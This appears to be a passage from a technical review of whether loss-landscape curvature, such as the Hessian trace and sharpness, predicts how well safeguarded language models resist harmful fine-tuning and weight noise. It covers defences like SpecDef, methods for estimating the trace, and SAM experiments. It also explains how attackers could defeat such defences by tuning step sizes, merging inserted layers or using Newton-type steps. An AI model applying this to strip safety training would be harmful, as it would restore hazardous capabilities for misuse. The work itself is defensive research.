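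After random noise, the expected excess loss along a direction with curvature λ between zero and 1/h, summed over all steps, is s²/(2h(2 − hλ)). This lies between s²/(4h) and s²/(2h), however small λ is. The total delay therefore depends on the step size and on how many directions have any curvature. Two losses with very different traces can have nearly the same total if the attacker uses the same step size on both.

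### Adding the size of the gradient

A defender needs a lower bound on the loss that remains. Nguyen and colleagues derive one for full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the entire dataset. As before, they assume that every curvature lies between m and M, both positive, and also that the loss has a global minimum. If κ is above 2 and h is at least 1/(κM) but below 2/M, the excess after t + 1 steps is at least

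(1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ × starting excess − (h − 1/(κM))(1 − 1/κ²) Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻ⁱ⁾‖gᵢ‖²,

where gᵢ is the gradient at step i. They print the sum as starting at i = 1, but it has to start at i = 0, since otherwise the bound fails for a single step along a steep direction. For smaller step sizes they prove a similar bound with the same two ingredients.

The first term is large when the condition number is large. The second limits the effect the gradients can have had, and it is small when the gradients are small. In the running example, with κ = 1,000, h = 0.01 and a starting excess of 1, the bound for the shallow displacement guarantees that at least 0.995 of the excess is left after one step, and the true figure is 0.998. For the steep displacement, the bound is about −1, which guarantees nothing, and the true figure is zero.

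Nguyen and colleagues also give an upper bound with a gradient term, which disappears when h = 1/M and leaves the classical result.

Only the first gradient is available at release. Under the convexity assumption this doesn't matter much, because gradient descent with a step size below 2/M never makes the gradient longer, so a short gradient stays short. Convexity also implies that the distance to the harmful optimum is at least the excess loss divided by the gradient's length, so the optimum is far away when the gradient is short relative to the excess loss. For example, an excess loss of 1 and a gradient length of 0.01 mean a distance of at least 100.

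Fine-tuning can start slowly where the loss is nearly flat, then speed up as the weights move and the gradient grows. In the earlier one-weight model of unlearning, the probability of the harmful token was 1/(1 + exp(4 − w²)). At w = 0.01, the loss is 4.02 and the gradient has length 0.02. If training starts there with a step size of 0.1, the loss is still 3.89 after 20 steps but below 0.09 after 35. The curvature at the start is negative, which breaks the theorem's assumption, and each early step increases the gradient. A developer who measured the gradient at release, or watched only the first 20 steps, would greatly overestimate the defence.

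### Should the harmful loss be flat or sharp?

Based on this theory, some defenders want the harmful loss to be flat, so that gradients are too small to help an attacker. Others want it to be sharp, so that an attacker has to take tiny steps.

Nguyen and colleagues try to flatten the harmful loss by making its gradient small. Their training objective penalises how much a step of fixed length ρ along the harmful gradient g would reduce that loss, which is ρ‖g‖ to first order. The approach assumes that the flat region is wide compared with the attacker's steps and that the attacker can't take larger ones. Rosati and colleagues, in their work on the limits of convergence-rate control, doubt the second assumption because larger steps remain stable where the loss has little curvature.

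The one-step formula makes their objection precise. The largest possible reduction in loss is ‖g‖²/2c, at a step size of 1/c. If a defender makes the gradient and the curvature ten times smaller, an attacker can use a step size ten times as large and move the weights just as far. The plateau helps only if it lowers ‖g‖²/c relative to the loss still to be removed. The popular optimiser AdamW makes the step-size adjustment automatically, since it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

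The case for sharpness starts from the stability limit on step size, 2/M. Rosati and colleagues add that step sizes can also be too small to have any numerical effect, and that many language models fail to learn below 10⁻⁶. A defender who lowers the stability limit below that level leaves the attacker with no step size that works. Their method, SpecDef, scales up the largest singular values (stretching factors) of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers to keep the model's outputs the same. This makes the Hessian's top eigenvalue much larger without changing how the model behaves.

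They reject two other ways of slowing an attacker. Moving the weights far from the harmful optimum is difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum is difficult because such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* proposes such a trap, so this point is also disputed.

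A sharp direction slows relearning if the attacker needs to move in other directions. Suppose a harmful loss has curvature 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions and is flat in all others. A single gradient descent step with step size h = 10 reaches the minimum. Adding one direction with curvature 100 forces the step size below 0.02, so halving the excess loss along the original directions takes more than 170 steps.

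But sharpness speeds up relearning if the sharp direction is the one the attacker needs. Suppose the harmful answer in the earlier two-layer toy network is now 2, so the loss is ½(ab − 2)². The loss is 0.5 both at a = b = 1, where the trace is again 2, and at a = 10, b = 0.1, where the trace is again 100.01. At a step size of 0.01, the sharp version learns the harmful answer almost perfectly in one step, while the balanced version takes more than 60 steps to reduce the loss to 0.01. An attacker who can tune the step size needs only one step for either version, using a step size of about 0.41 for the balanced one. A larger trace therefore speeds up relearning or makes no difference in this example, whereas it went with slower relearning in the previous one.

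Rosati and colleagues also found in practice that, with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, moderate multipliers at first made learning faster. They intend the method only for multipliers high enough to make training diverge. Their theory, too, relies on the number of steps sufficient for an attacker, so it doesn't rule out a faster attack. This number grows with the square of M for ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, and with the square root of M for Nesterov's accelerated method on a convex loss.

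An attacker can also undo the sharpness. Rosati and colleagues prove that inserting at most (k − 1)n extra linear layers into a network with n layers can reduce the largest singular value to its k-th root. For example, doubling the number of layers would reduce a value of 10,000 to 100. An attacker who spots SpecDef's cancelling layers can merge them with their neighbours. In theory, an attacker could also use Newton's method, which divides the movement along each principal direction by the curvature there and reaches the minimum of any quadratic with positive curvatures in a single step. Computing that step exactly is infeasible for a large model, and Rosati and colleagues argue that practical approximations are still sensitive to their defence.

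The "flat" and "sharp" approaches are more similar than their names suggest. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the size of the harmful gradient, raise the largest curvature and lower the smallest. This fits their bound, since the largest curvature limits the step size and a smaller gradient means each step makes less progress. But it gives developers no target for the trace, because raising the largest curvature tends to increase the trace while lowering other curvatures reduces it. A successful defence of this type could therefore have a high or a low trace.

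### From random directions to the worst direction

The best argument for a connection between noise and fine-tuning comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They took several models with about 7 to 8 billion weights and measured how test scores changed as they moved those weights. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests, and they scored each answer as right or wrong.

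When the weights moved in a random direction, scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. The paper calls this shape a most-case basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, it establishes with 99% confidence that noise of 0.01 per weight leaves the refusal score intact in over 90% of directions. Across 7 billion weights, this noise has a total length of about 840. Along the most damaging direction found by a search, a small movement destroyed all capabilities.

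Fine-tuning fell between the two. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning for one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly but knowledge, mathematics and coding scores held up. A direction can therefore be close to the worst for one capability and harmless for others.

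Chen and colleagues then prove that for a smoothed model, one that averages over noisy copies of the weights, the size of the most-case basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning. The argument is that noise clouds around two nearby sets of weights overlap, so the averages over them can't differ much. Let p be the average score of the noisy copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The best guarantee that follows from p alone is that, after the weights move a distance D in any direction, the average is still at least

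Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s).

One could apply this to relearning by defining the score as the share of hazardous questions that a model fails to answer. If nearly all noisy copies of the original model fail these questions, nearly all noisy copies of any fine-tuned model close enough to the original will fail them too.

With s = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the average is guaranteed to stay above one half only while D is less than 0.013. The first step of AdamW changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate, so full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves the weight vector about 0.84 in that step, or 65 times the guaranteed distance. Raising p to 0.999999 extends the guaranteed distance only to 0.048.

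A better proof could not extend the guarantee from random noise to fine-tuning, because a model can withstand most random noise and still be a short, well-aimed move from a large change in behaviour. For example, if a score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the boundary is 0.013 away from the released weights, noise might cross it in only 10% of draws because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. A move of 0.013 straight towards the boundary would still reach it. Tests in random directions would give the same result for a model with a wide basin. The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies, whereas a developer releases a single set of weights and an attacker has no reason to add noise to them.

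The trace also limits how far fine-tuning can raise the loss from a minimum. No curvature is negative there, so the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the trace. To second order, a weight change of length r can therefore raise the loss by at most r²/2 times the trace. If the trace were small enough, harmful capability would survive fine-tuning in every direction. But this limit is d times the average rise from random noise of the same length, where d is the number of weights, for example 6.9 billion. It also applies only to rises from a minimum. If a model has lost the capability, what matters is how far the loss can fall. A small trace does not limit that fall, because the gradient may be large and negative curvatures may cancel positive ones.

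## Estimating the trace in a language model

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to write out. The trace depends only on the diagonal entries, but computing them exactly takes one second-derivative calculation per weight. At one calculation per second, this would take more than 200 years for a model with 6.9 billion weights. Researchers therefore estimate the trace from random samples.

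### Hutchinson's method

The software that computes gradients for training can also multiply the Hessian by any vector v without forming the Hessian. It computes the gradient g, sums the products gⱼvⱼ, and differentiates the sum with respect to every weight. Entry i of the result is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, so the result is Hv.

Hutchinson's method turns these products into an estimate of the trace:

1. Fix the model's weights and a set of harmful text.
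2. Draw a random vector v, called a probe, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Compute Hv, then vᵀHv, which is the sum of vᵢ(Hv)ᵢ over all weights.
4. Repeat with new probes and average the results.

As in the noise formula, the off-diagonal terms average to zero, and each diagonal entry is multiplied by vᵢ², which is always 1. In the two-weight example, where H has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), vᵀHv is 11 if the entries of v have the same sign and 3 if they have opposite signs. These two values average to 7, which is the trace of H.

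Each probe takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient calculation and needs more memory. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that language models usually run on optimised attention code, such as Flash Attention, that typically lacks second derivatives. Partly for this reason, most curvature studies have used networks of only about 10 million weights. One can switch to slower attention code, or approximate Hv by the difference between the gradients at w + εv and w − εv, divided by 2ε.

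### How many probes

If the entries of v are ±1, the variance of vᵀHv is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of H, which is 16 in the example. If the entries are Gaussian with variance 1, the variance is 2 × trace(H²), or 74. Averaging m probes divides either variance by m. The average squared length of Hv is trace(H²), as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) explains for another matrix. A developer can therefore use the same probes to estimate trace(H²) and put an error bar on the trace estimate.

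If no curvature is negative, trace(H²) is at most the square of the trace, so the standard error with m Gaussian probes is at most √(2/m) times the trace. This bound is 45% of the trace for 10 probes and 18% for 64. The error is smaller when the curvature is spread over many directions. With 10 probes, it is 14% of the trace for the earlier loss with ten curvatures of 50 and 990 of 0.01, and it would be 1.4% if all 1,000 curvatures were equal.

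With Hutchinson's method, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many Hessian-vector products. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) reduces this number by treating the directions of highest curvature separately. The algorithm uses a third of its products to find those directions approximately, a third to compute their share of the trace exactly, and a third to estimate the rest with Hutchinson's method. When no eigenvalue is negative, making the error ten times smaller takes only about ten times as many products, and according to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), no algorithm can do substantially better on every matrix. However, each direction the algorithm stores has one entry per weight, so 20 directions for a model with 6.9 billion weights fill about 550 gigabytes.

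### Text, precision and layers

Using more probes doesn't reduce the error from having a limited sample of harmful text. The trace of an average loss is the average of the traces on individual passages, weighted by length if the loss averages over tokens. A developer can therefore draw a new probe for each passage and use the spread across passages to compute an error bar that covers both the randomness of the probes and the limited sample of text. This works only if the passages are independent, so 100 excerpts from one manual would give an error bar that is too small.

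The trace needs to be estimated on the same text for every model being compared. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) selects its batches once and uses them for every model, with 10 probes each, and divides the trace by the number of weights.

Rounding can also spoil the measurement. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 to a weight of that size is usually lost in rounding. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, used 32-bit numbers and slower attention code, and checked their second derivatives against differences between gradients. They accepted any ratio between the two from 0.5 to 2, but two of their nine models still failed the check.

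The trace also depends on which weights it covers. Setting the entries of v to zero outside some layers restricts the trace to those layers. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices A and B whose product BA is added to a weight matrix. A trace over the LoRA weights is not comparable with one over the whole model. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko note that it can change even when the model does not, since doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same.

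Some layers need no probes, because their trace has a formula. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's exact formula covers the output layer, and *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) gives one for linear layers with LoRA that uses the layers' inputs and the second derivatives with respect to their outputs.

### The Fisher and Gauss-Newton shortcuts

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, estimate the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which requires no second derivatives. They pick a position in a text, draw a token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and compute the squared length of the gradient of that token's log probability. They average this over 64 draws per model, from four positions in each of 16 examples. Each draw takes one ordinary gradient calculation.

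The connection to the Hessian is the Bartlett identity. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to token k. Differentiating the loss −ln pₖ twice and taking the trace gives

trace of ∇²(−ln pₖ) = ‖∇ ln pₖ‖² − (trace of ∇²pₖ)/pₖ,

where ∇ stands for the gradient and ∇² for the Hessian. Now average over all tokens, weighting token k by pₖ. In the last term the weights cancel the denominators and leave the sum of the second derivatives of all the probabilities. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the average of ‖∇ ln pₖ‖² is left, which is the Fisher trace.

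The cancellation works only if the tokens are sampled from the model's predictions, so that token k comes up with probability pₖ. The harmful-content loss instead uses the tokens in the text. The two traces are guaranteed to agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. O'Neill and colleagues state this condition and say that base models, before fine-tuning, are far from meeting it on their tasks.

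A model can meet the condition and still have a high loss if the text is inherently unpredictable. But a model that has lost a harmful capability, or never had it, gives low probabilities to tokens that regularly occur in harmful text. It therefore fails the condition, and the identity no longer guarantees anything about its Hessian trace.

In the earlier one-weight model of unlearning, where the harmful token has probability 1/(1 + exp(4 − w²)), the error can be large when the harmful text always contains that token.

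| | Predicts badly (w = 1) | Predicts well (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful token | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| Hessian trace | −1.72 | 0.23 |
| Fisher trace (token drawn from the model) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Squared gradient for the actual token | 3.63 | 0.0016 |

When the model predicts the text well, the Fisher trace overestimates the Hessian trace by about 6%. When it predicts the text badly, the Fisher trace is small and positive, even though noise would lower the loss on average. Using the actual token instead of one sampled from the model makes the estimate worse in both cases.

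Random draws also give unreliable estimates when the model is confident. At w = 3, the draw is the harmful token 99.3% of the time, and that token's squared gradient is 0.0016. The other token is rare, but its squared gradient is about 35.5, so it contributes nearly all of the average. With 64 draws, there is a 65% chance that the other token never comes up, and the estimate is then about 150 times too small. The problem may be milder in a real model, which has many tokens and positions, but an error bar computed from the draws would not reveal the underestimate if the rare tokens were missing.

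The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which never contributes negative curvature, has the same trace as the Fisher matrix for next-token prediction. Hutchinson's method can estimate this trace without sampling tokens. At each position, it measures how fast each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes as the weights move along a random direction v. The variance of these rates, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities, is that position's contribution to the Gauss-Newton part of vᵀHv. The calculation always includes rare tokens, which sampling can miss. But it doesn't use the actual next token, so the estimate is as misleading as the Fisher trace on badly predicted text.

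### When positive and negative curvatures cancel

The full Hessian trace avoids this bias but can be very hard to estimate. Hutchinson's method failed Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's preregistered stability check with both 8 and 64 probes. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was above 0.5 in 10 of 14 cases, and the mean trace was negative on two models.

Their explanation is that the models were not at a minimum of the loss, so large positive and negative curvatures could nearly cancel in the trace. For example, if a loss has ten curvatures of 50, ten of −49 and 980 of 0.01, the trace is 19.8, but an estimate from a single Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of 313. With 64 probes, the standard deviation is still about twice the trace, and about three in ten estimates are negative. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the trace would take about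 25,000 probes.

The error bound for Hutchinson's method scales with the square root of trace(H²), which is 221 here, rather than with the trace. Hutch++ would help in this example because only 20 directions cause the problem, but it would help less if the cancellation involved thousands. Summing the absolute values of the curvatures would avoid cancellation, but that sum doesn't predict the average effect of noise, because negative curvatures offset positive ones in that average.

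A rough estimate may still be accurate enough to show that the average effect of noise is small, but not to rank two models whose traces are both close to zero.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the trace for LoRA weights, using a loss over 32 examples of ordinary tasks such as judging film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. The estimate may be more stable for a whole model on harmful text that it predicts well. But a model that has lost the capability is also away from the minimum of the harmful-content loss, so the same cancellation could occur.

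### Adding noise directly

A developer could instead run the experiment whose result the trace is supposed to predict. They would add noise to a copy of the model, measure the change in harmful-content loss, restore the weights and repeat. This method needs no derivatives and works with optimised attention code.

Single draws are inefficient when the gradient is large. With noise of 0.001 per weight, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found correlations of 0.70 to 1.00 between the actual changes in loss and those that the gradient alone predicted. The gradient's contribution averages out, but only slowly. Using each draw twice, once as e and once as −e, cancels it immediately. The average of the two changes is

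½[L(w + e) + L(w − e)] − L(w) ≈ ½eᵀHe.

In the earlier example with ten curvatures of 50, a gradient of length 10 and noise of 0.01 per weight, estimating the average rise in loss to within a 10% standard error takes about 1,560 single draws but only about 20 pairs.

If e is s times a probe v, dividing the result by s²/2 gives vᵀHv. Paired noise is therefore Hutchinson's method without derivatives, and it has the same difficulty when positive and negative curvatures cancel. Rounding hides the change in loss if the noise is too small, and the fourth-order terms become significant if it is too large. Near a loss of 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so much smaller changes are lost.

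A developer who wants to know how a particular amount of noise changes the harmful-content loss doesn't need the trace, because they can add the noise to copies of the model and measure the loss directly. This measurement includes the higher-order terms that the trace formula omits, and the developer can also run a test such as WMDP on the same copies. If the noise draws are unpaired, the results also show how much the outcome varies between copies.

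The trace can still show how much of the sensitivity comes from each layer. Summing vᵢ(Hv)ᵢ over the weights of one layer estimates that layer's trace, so one set of probes covers every layer. A developer can then predict, without another experiment, the effect of small noise scaled differently in each layer. The trace can also serve as a training penalty, which *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used to make image classifiers less sensitive to memory errors in their weights.

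Kalra and colleagues measure curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, which neither method above does, and they use only forward passes. They move along a training update, doubling or halving the step size until they have bracketed the size at which the loss starts to rise, and then narrow the range. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They define critical sharpness as 2 divided by that step size. A second version measures the sharpness of one loss along the updates for another.

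A developer could apply the second version to the harmful-content loss during harmless fine-tuning. To second order, this critical sharpness equals the curvature term divided by the slope of the loss along the update. At a minimum of the harmful-content loss, the slope is zero and any step in a direction of positive curvature raises the loss, so critical sharpness is infinite even if the curvature is small. For a model that still has the harmful capability, plotting the loss along the update would be more informative.

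### What a credible measurement reports

A trace estimate needs an error bar that covers variation from both the probes and the text. It should be reported with the harmful-content loss and the weights, text and numerical precision used. Comparing training methods also requires several models per method. Pranto and colleagues report an average trace of 128.6 for small digit classifiers with standard training, with a standard deviation of 61.9 over repeated measurements on five models. With that much spread, a difference of 30 between two individual models would be little evidence of a difference between training methods.

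The gradient's length shows whether the trace or the slope dominates the effect of a single noise draw. Sampling error in the text makes the gradient look longer than it is. The dot product of gradients computed separately on two halves of the text is an unbiased estimate of the squared length.

Computing the trace on ordinary text too, with the same weights and probes, shows whether the sensitivity is specific to harmful content. If one model's trace is half of another's on both kinds of text, the difference may only reflect general robustness or the scale of the weights. The model with the larger trace would then have more fragile useful capabilities as well.

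The last item is a check of the estimate against the effect of actual noise on new passages, ones the developer did not use to estimate the trace. New passages are needed because a curvature-based forecast by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko failed on new data. The developer should measure the average rise in loss at several noise levels and divide it by the predicted rise, which is half the noise variance times the trace. A ratio close to 1 supports the estimate, and the trace is a reliable guide only up to the noise level at which the ratio departs from 1.

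## Experiments on general capability

Researchers who test whether sharpness predicts damage from weight changes usually measure the damage in pretraining loss, a model's average loss on general web text. None of these studies measured loss on harmful content. If a model loses harmful knowledge much as it loses other knowledge, the results carry over to models that still have a harmful capability. The results are weaker evidence about relearning, because most of the experiments measure what a model forgets rather than what it regains.

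In some experiments, researchers change how they train a model and test whether it becomes less fragile. This can show that the training method matters, but the method may change many things besides curvature. Other researchers measure the curvature of existing models and compare it with how badly those models are damaged later. A correlation doesn't show that curvature causes the damage, but it is enough for a developer choosing between finished models if it also holds for models outside the study.

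### Longer pretraining makes models more fragile

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and then added Gaussian noise to the weights. For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining also lowered the perplexity before noise. As the number of tokens increased, the perplexity after noise therefore fell at first and then rose, and with more noise it started to rise at a smaller number of tokens.

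Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. In practice people tune the learning rate, and a fragile model might do well enough with a smaller one, so the researchers also tested each model at the rate that worked best on the new task. On four of six datasets, web-text perplexity after fine-tuning still eventually got worse with more pretraining. Smaller rates could delay this, but the models then learned the new task less well.

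The effect also appeared in a public model, OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Both versions are snapshots from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differ in learning rate as well as number of tokens. The small models don't have this problem because the researchers lowered the learning rate to zero for each one. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

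Springer and colleagues also analyse a simple network in which one can calculate the Hessian trace, which, unlike the length of pretraining, is a measure of curvature. The network multiplies its input by two d × d matrices, W₂ and then W₁. Its loss is the sum of the squared entries of W₁W₂ − A, where A is a target matrix with singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the singular values roughly one at a time, largest first.

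Suppose that the network has fully learned the first n singular values and none of the others, and that the two matrices share the learned values equally. If every weight receives noise with variance s², the average loss is

Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₙ₎ σᵢ² + 2ds² Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₙ₎ σᵢ + d³s⁴.

The first sum is the loss before noise. The Hessian trace is 4d times the sum of the learned singular values, so the middle term is half the noise variance times the trace. Learning σₙ removes σₙ² from the first sum and adds 2ds²σₙ to the middle term, so it raises the average loss after noise if σₙ is below 2ds². Springer and colleagues prove that for some noise levels there is a point after which learning any further singular value raises this average loss.

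For example, if d = 4, the singular values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the noise variance is 0.2, then values below 1.6 are not worth learning.

| Singular values learned | Hessian trace | Loss before noise | Average loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 14 | 23.0 |
| 4, 3 | 112 | 5 | 18.8 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 144 | 1 | 18.0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 160 | 0 | 18.6 |

A larger trace goes with a larger rise in loss here. But the networks in the upper rows have a small trace because they have learned little, and they still perform worst after noise. A developer who compared only the traces would wrongly conclude that these networks are robust.

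A second theorem covers fine-tuning towards a new target with the same singular directions but larger singular values. If the network has learned a singular value σₙ, fine-tuning changes it to the new value, τₙ, which adds (τₙ − σₙ)² to the original loss. If the network hasn't learned σₙ, its corresponding singular value stays at zero. The damage therefore grows with every singular value learned in pretraining. When τₙ is more than twice σₙ, the original loss ends up higher than if the network had never learned σₙ. For example, with σₙ = 1 and τₙ = 3, the error is 4 instead of 1. A penalty that keeps the product of the weights close to its starting value delays the damage but also hampers learning the new task.

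This theorem can't be used in reverse to predict relearning. The idealised network never learns a singular value during fine-tuning that it missed in pretraining, so a missing capability would stay missing. Real models, however, quickly recover capabilities after unlearning.

### Training for flatter minima

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Ishaan Watts and colleagues, is the most extensive intervention study. They pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens in more than 80 runs, then did 3,500 fine-tuning runs on data covering computer code, mathematics, instructions and music.

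The researchers mainly compare AdamW with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which others have used to make unlearning last. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice as much compute as AdamW. The researchers tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gives AdamW an advantage.

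A model that barely changes during fine-tuning also barely forgets, so the experiments fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal loss on the new task. For the models with 60 million weights and 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM. These increases mean that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 39% and 10%, respectively.

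SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It was largest for code and music and smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset, perhaps because Tülu-3 is closer to the pretraining text. SAM models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the advantage doesn't arise just because SAM models often had a slightly worse pretraining loss and therefore less to forget.

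They repeated the comparison with Gaussian noise instead of fine-tuning. In each layer, the norm of the noise was between 0.9% and 2.5% of the norm of the weights. When noise is scaled to each layer, the average rise in loss depends on the weighted sum of layer traces given earlier, so this test matches the trace formula more closely than their others. Loss rose less in the SAM models, and the gap was again widest after the most pretraining. SAM therefore probably lowered the weighted sum, unless the noise was large enough for higher-order terms to account for the difference.

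Two simpler changes had similar effects: raising the peak learning rate in pretraining and shortening annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Theory and experiments suggest that gradient descent with step size h settles where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about 2/h, so larger steps should lead to less sharp weights. Annealing over 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. Because three different interventions had similar effects, the cause is probably not specific to SAM, though all three could share some effect on the model besides lower curvature.

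Watts and colleagues also tested quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values to save memory. The rounding isn't aimed at a particular task, so it is somewhat like random noise. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, quantizing models with 60 million weights to 4 bits per weight raised their loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After much longer pretraining, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW.

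### The results at one billion weights

Training a large model entirely with SAM would take a lot of extra compute. In the small models, using SAM only during annealing kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the compute. Watts and colleagues therefore took OLMo-2-1B, a public model with about a billion weights that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW. The two versions had nearly the same average score on ten benchmarks, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 with AdamW.

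The SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark score after fine-tuning on MetaMath and 22% less after fine-tuning on StackMathQA, both mathematics datasets. It lost 35% less after fine-tuning on Tülu-3. These figures depend on the fine-tuning loss at which the researchers chose to compare the two versions, and the published settings list only one random seed.

The paper is inconsistent about MusicPile, the music dataset. In the results section, the researchers describe the SAM version as more robust on all four datasets but give no percentage for MusicPile. In the conclusion, they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. Counting three successes out of four is safer because the conclusion explicitly discusses the exception. The exception fits poorly with the small-model results, where music was among the datasets on which SAM helped most.

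Quantization to 4 bits lowered the average score to 38.9 with AdamW and 40.6 with SAM. Measured from 43.2 in both cases, the SAM version lost 40% less. But about four fifths of the difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the AdamW version scored 21.6 after quantization and the SAM version 35.2. Over the other nine benchmarks, the SAM version lost only 17% less. On MMLU, which like WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, quantization lowered the score by 2.1 points with AdamW and 1.8 with SAM. If harmful knowledge behaves like the knowledge in MMLU, the 40% figure greatly overstates how well flatter weights would preserve it.

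### Whether curvature explains the difference

If the pretraining loss has almost no slope when fine-tuning starts, a weight change Δ from fine-tuning should, as before, raise that loss by about half the squared length of Δ times the curvature in the direction of Δ. Watts and colleagues checked this formula on their 60-million-weight models by computing it for the actual weight changes from fine-tuning on StarCoder.

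The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small or pretraining was short, but it became a loose upper bound with more pretraining tokens. It was also less accurate for AdamW than for SAM. The errors therefore tended to be largest for the models predicted to be most fragile. The formula could still rank the models correctly while exaggerating the differences between them.

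The curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with longer pretraining, but it was lower and rose more slowly with SAM. A higher peak learning rate also lowered it. The researchers conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss in this direction rather than by shrinking the weight changes. That conclusion also depends on how far the weights moved, which curvature per unit length doesn't measure. The two versions also move in different directions during fine-tuning, as the researchers acknowledge, so the difference in curvature depends on both the model and its fine-tuning run.

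All this supports directional curvature rather than the trace. Watts and colleagues expected SAM to lower the trace because Wen and colleagues had derived this for SAM with one example per batch. With full batches, SAM should in theory lower the largest eigenvalue instead. The small models trained on batches of 256 sequences, so it's unclear how well the one-example theory applies to them.

Watts and colleagues also warn that SAM with small batches may lower the trace without lowering the curvature along the fine-tuning direction. In the earlier example, where the loss has ten curvatures of 50 and 990 of 0.01, halving the ten large curvatures would reduce the trace from 509.9 to 259.9 and roughly halve the average damage from noise. But fine-tuning along one of the other 990 directions would do as much damage as before.

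The developer also doesn't know the direction when they have to choose. Anyone can measure the curvature along Δ only after fine-tuning the model, and by then they can measure the damage directly. The trace is available at release, but these experiments didn't test whether its predictions would have been correct.

### Penalising the trace itself

Pranto and colleagues intervened directly on the Hessian trace by training image classifiers with a penalty on an estimate of it. They then corrupted the weights by flipping single bits in memory. They counted a weight as fragile if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

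The table shows their results for small classifiers of handwritten digits. AdaHessian is a training algorithm that uses second derivatives.

| Training method | Hessian trace (± standard deviation) | Share of fragile weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 124 ± 64 | 48.3% |
| AdaHessian | 127 ± 71 | 47.7% |
| SAM | 134 ± 75 | 48.6% |
| Trace penalty | 87 ± 39 | 38.8% |

SAM neither lowered the trace nor gave any protection. Only the method that lowered the trace made a clear difference, which fits the idea that the trace matters. However, the other three methods are practically tied on both measures, so the table effectively compares two groups. The standard deviations are also large compared with the drop in the trace.

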